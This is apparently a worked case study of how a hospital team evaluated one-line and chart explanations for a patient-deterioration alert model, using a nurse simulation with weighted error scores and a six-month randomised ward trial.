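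The supplier offers a SHAP chart with ten bars. The team drafts one line from the two inputs that raised the risk most, such as "Breathing rate 18 to 26 since 01:00, oxygen increased twice". In a two-month silent run, reviewers judge that 40% of the alerts concern patients who needed an urgent visit. They also find that 6% of the lines use a reading more than four hours old, so the team adds the time of the latest reading.

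Next, 24 nurses work through simulated alerts while a telephone interrupts them. Each nurse gets ten alerts with each display, in varying order, and four of every ten are right. Before the test, the team decides to count one missed patient as heavily as five unnecessary visits. It also agrees on three rules:

- remove the explanation if it gives no better error score than the alert alone;
- shorten it if the score is better but nurses make fewer than 80% of decisions within 30 seconds;
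- keep it if it passes both tests.

| | Alert alone | Alert and line | Alert and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to decision | 22 s | 25 s | 37 s |
| Decisions within 30 seconds | 90% | 85% | 38% |
| Visited when the alert was right | 77 of 96 | 81 of 96 | 82 of 96 |
| Visited when the alert was wrong | 72 of 144 | 54 of 144 | 69 of 144 |
| NASA-TLX | 48 | 47 | 58 |
| Error score per 100 alerts | 70 | 54 | 58 |

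The score for the alert alone comes from about 8 missed patients, which count for 40, and 30 unnecessary visits. The chart improves on that score but takes too long, so under the rule it is shortened to the line, which passes both tests. The line's main benefit is a drop in unnecessary visits from 50% to 37.5% of false alarms, though the plausible range for that drop is wide, roughly 1 to 24 percentage points.

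The team then tries the line on real wards for six months, with the chart behind a button. The software shows the line on a random half of 800 alerts. Nurses visit on 39% of false alarms with the line and 44% without it, and on 83% of correct alerts with the line and 82% without it. The benefit is smaller than in the simulation and could be due to chance. One possible reason for the smaller benefit is that nurses have learned from the line what to look for and now check for it even when the line is absent.

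Per 100 alerts, the line takes 5 minutes to read and prevents about 3 unnecessary visits of 8 minutes each, so the best estimate is a net saving of 19 minutes. The team therefore keeps the line and plans to repeat the comparison in a year, or sooner if the model changes. Nurses opened the chart for 30% of alerts in the first month but only 2% in the sixth, so the team removes the chart button and stores the chart for later reviews.

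A small change in the results would have reversed the decision about the line. If nurses had visited on only 76% of correct alerts with the line, they would have missed about 2.4 more patients per 100 alerts. By the team's weighting, that would have been as bad as 12 unnecessary visits, four times as many as the line prevented, and the team would then have been right to remove it.
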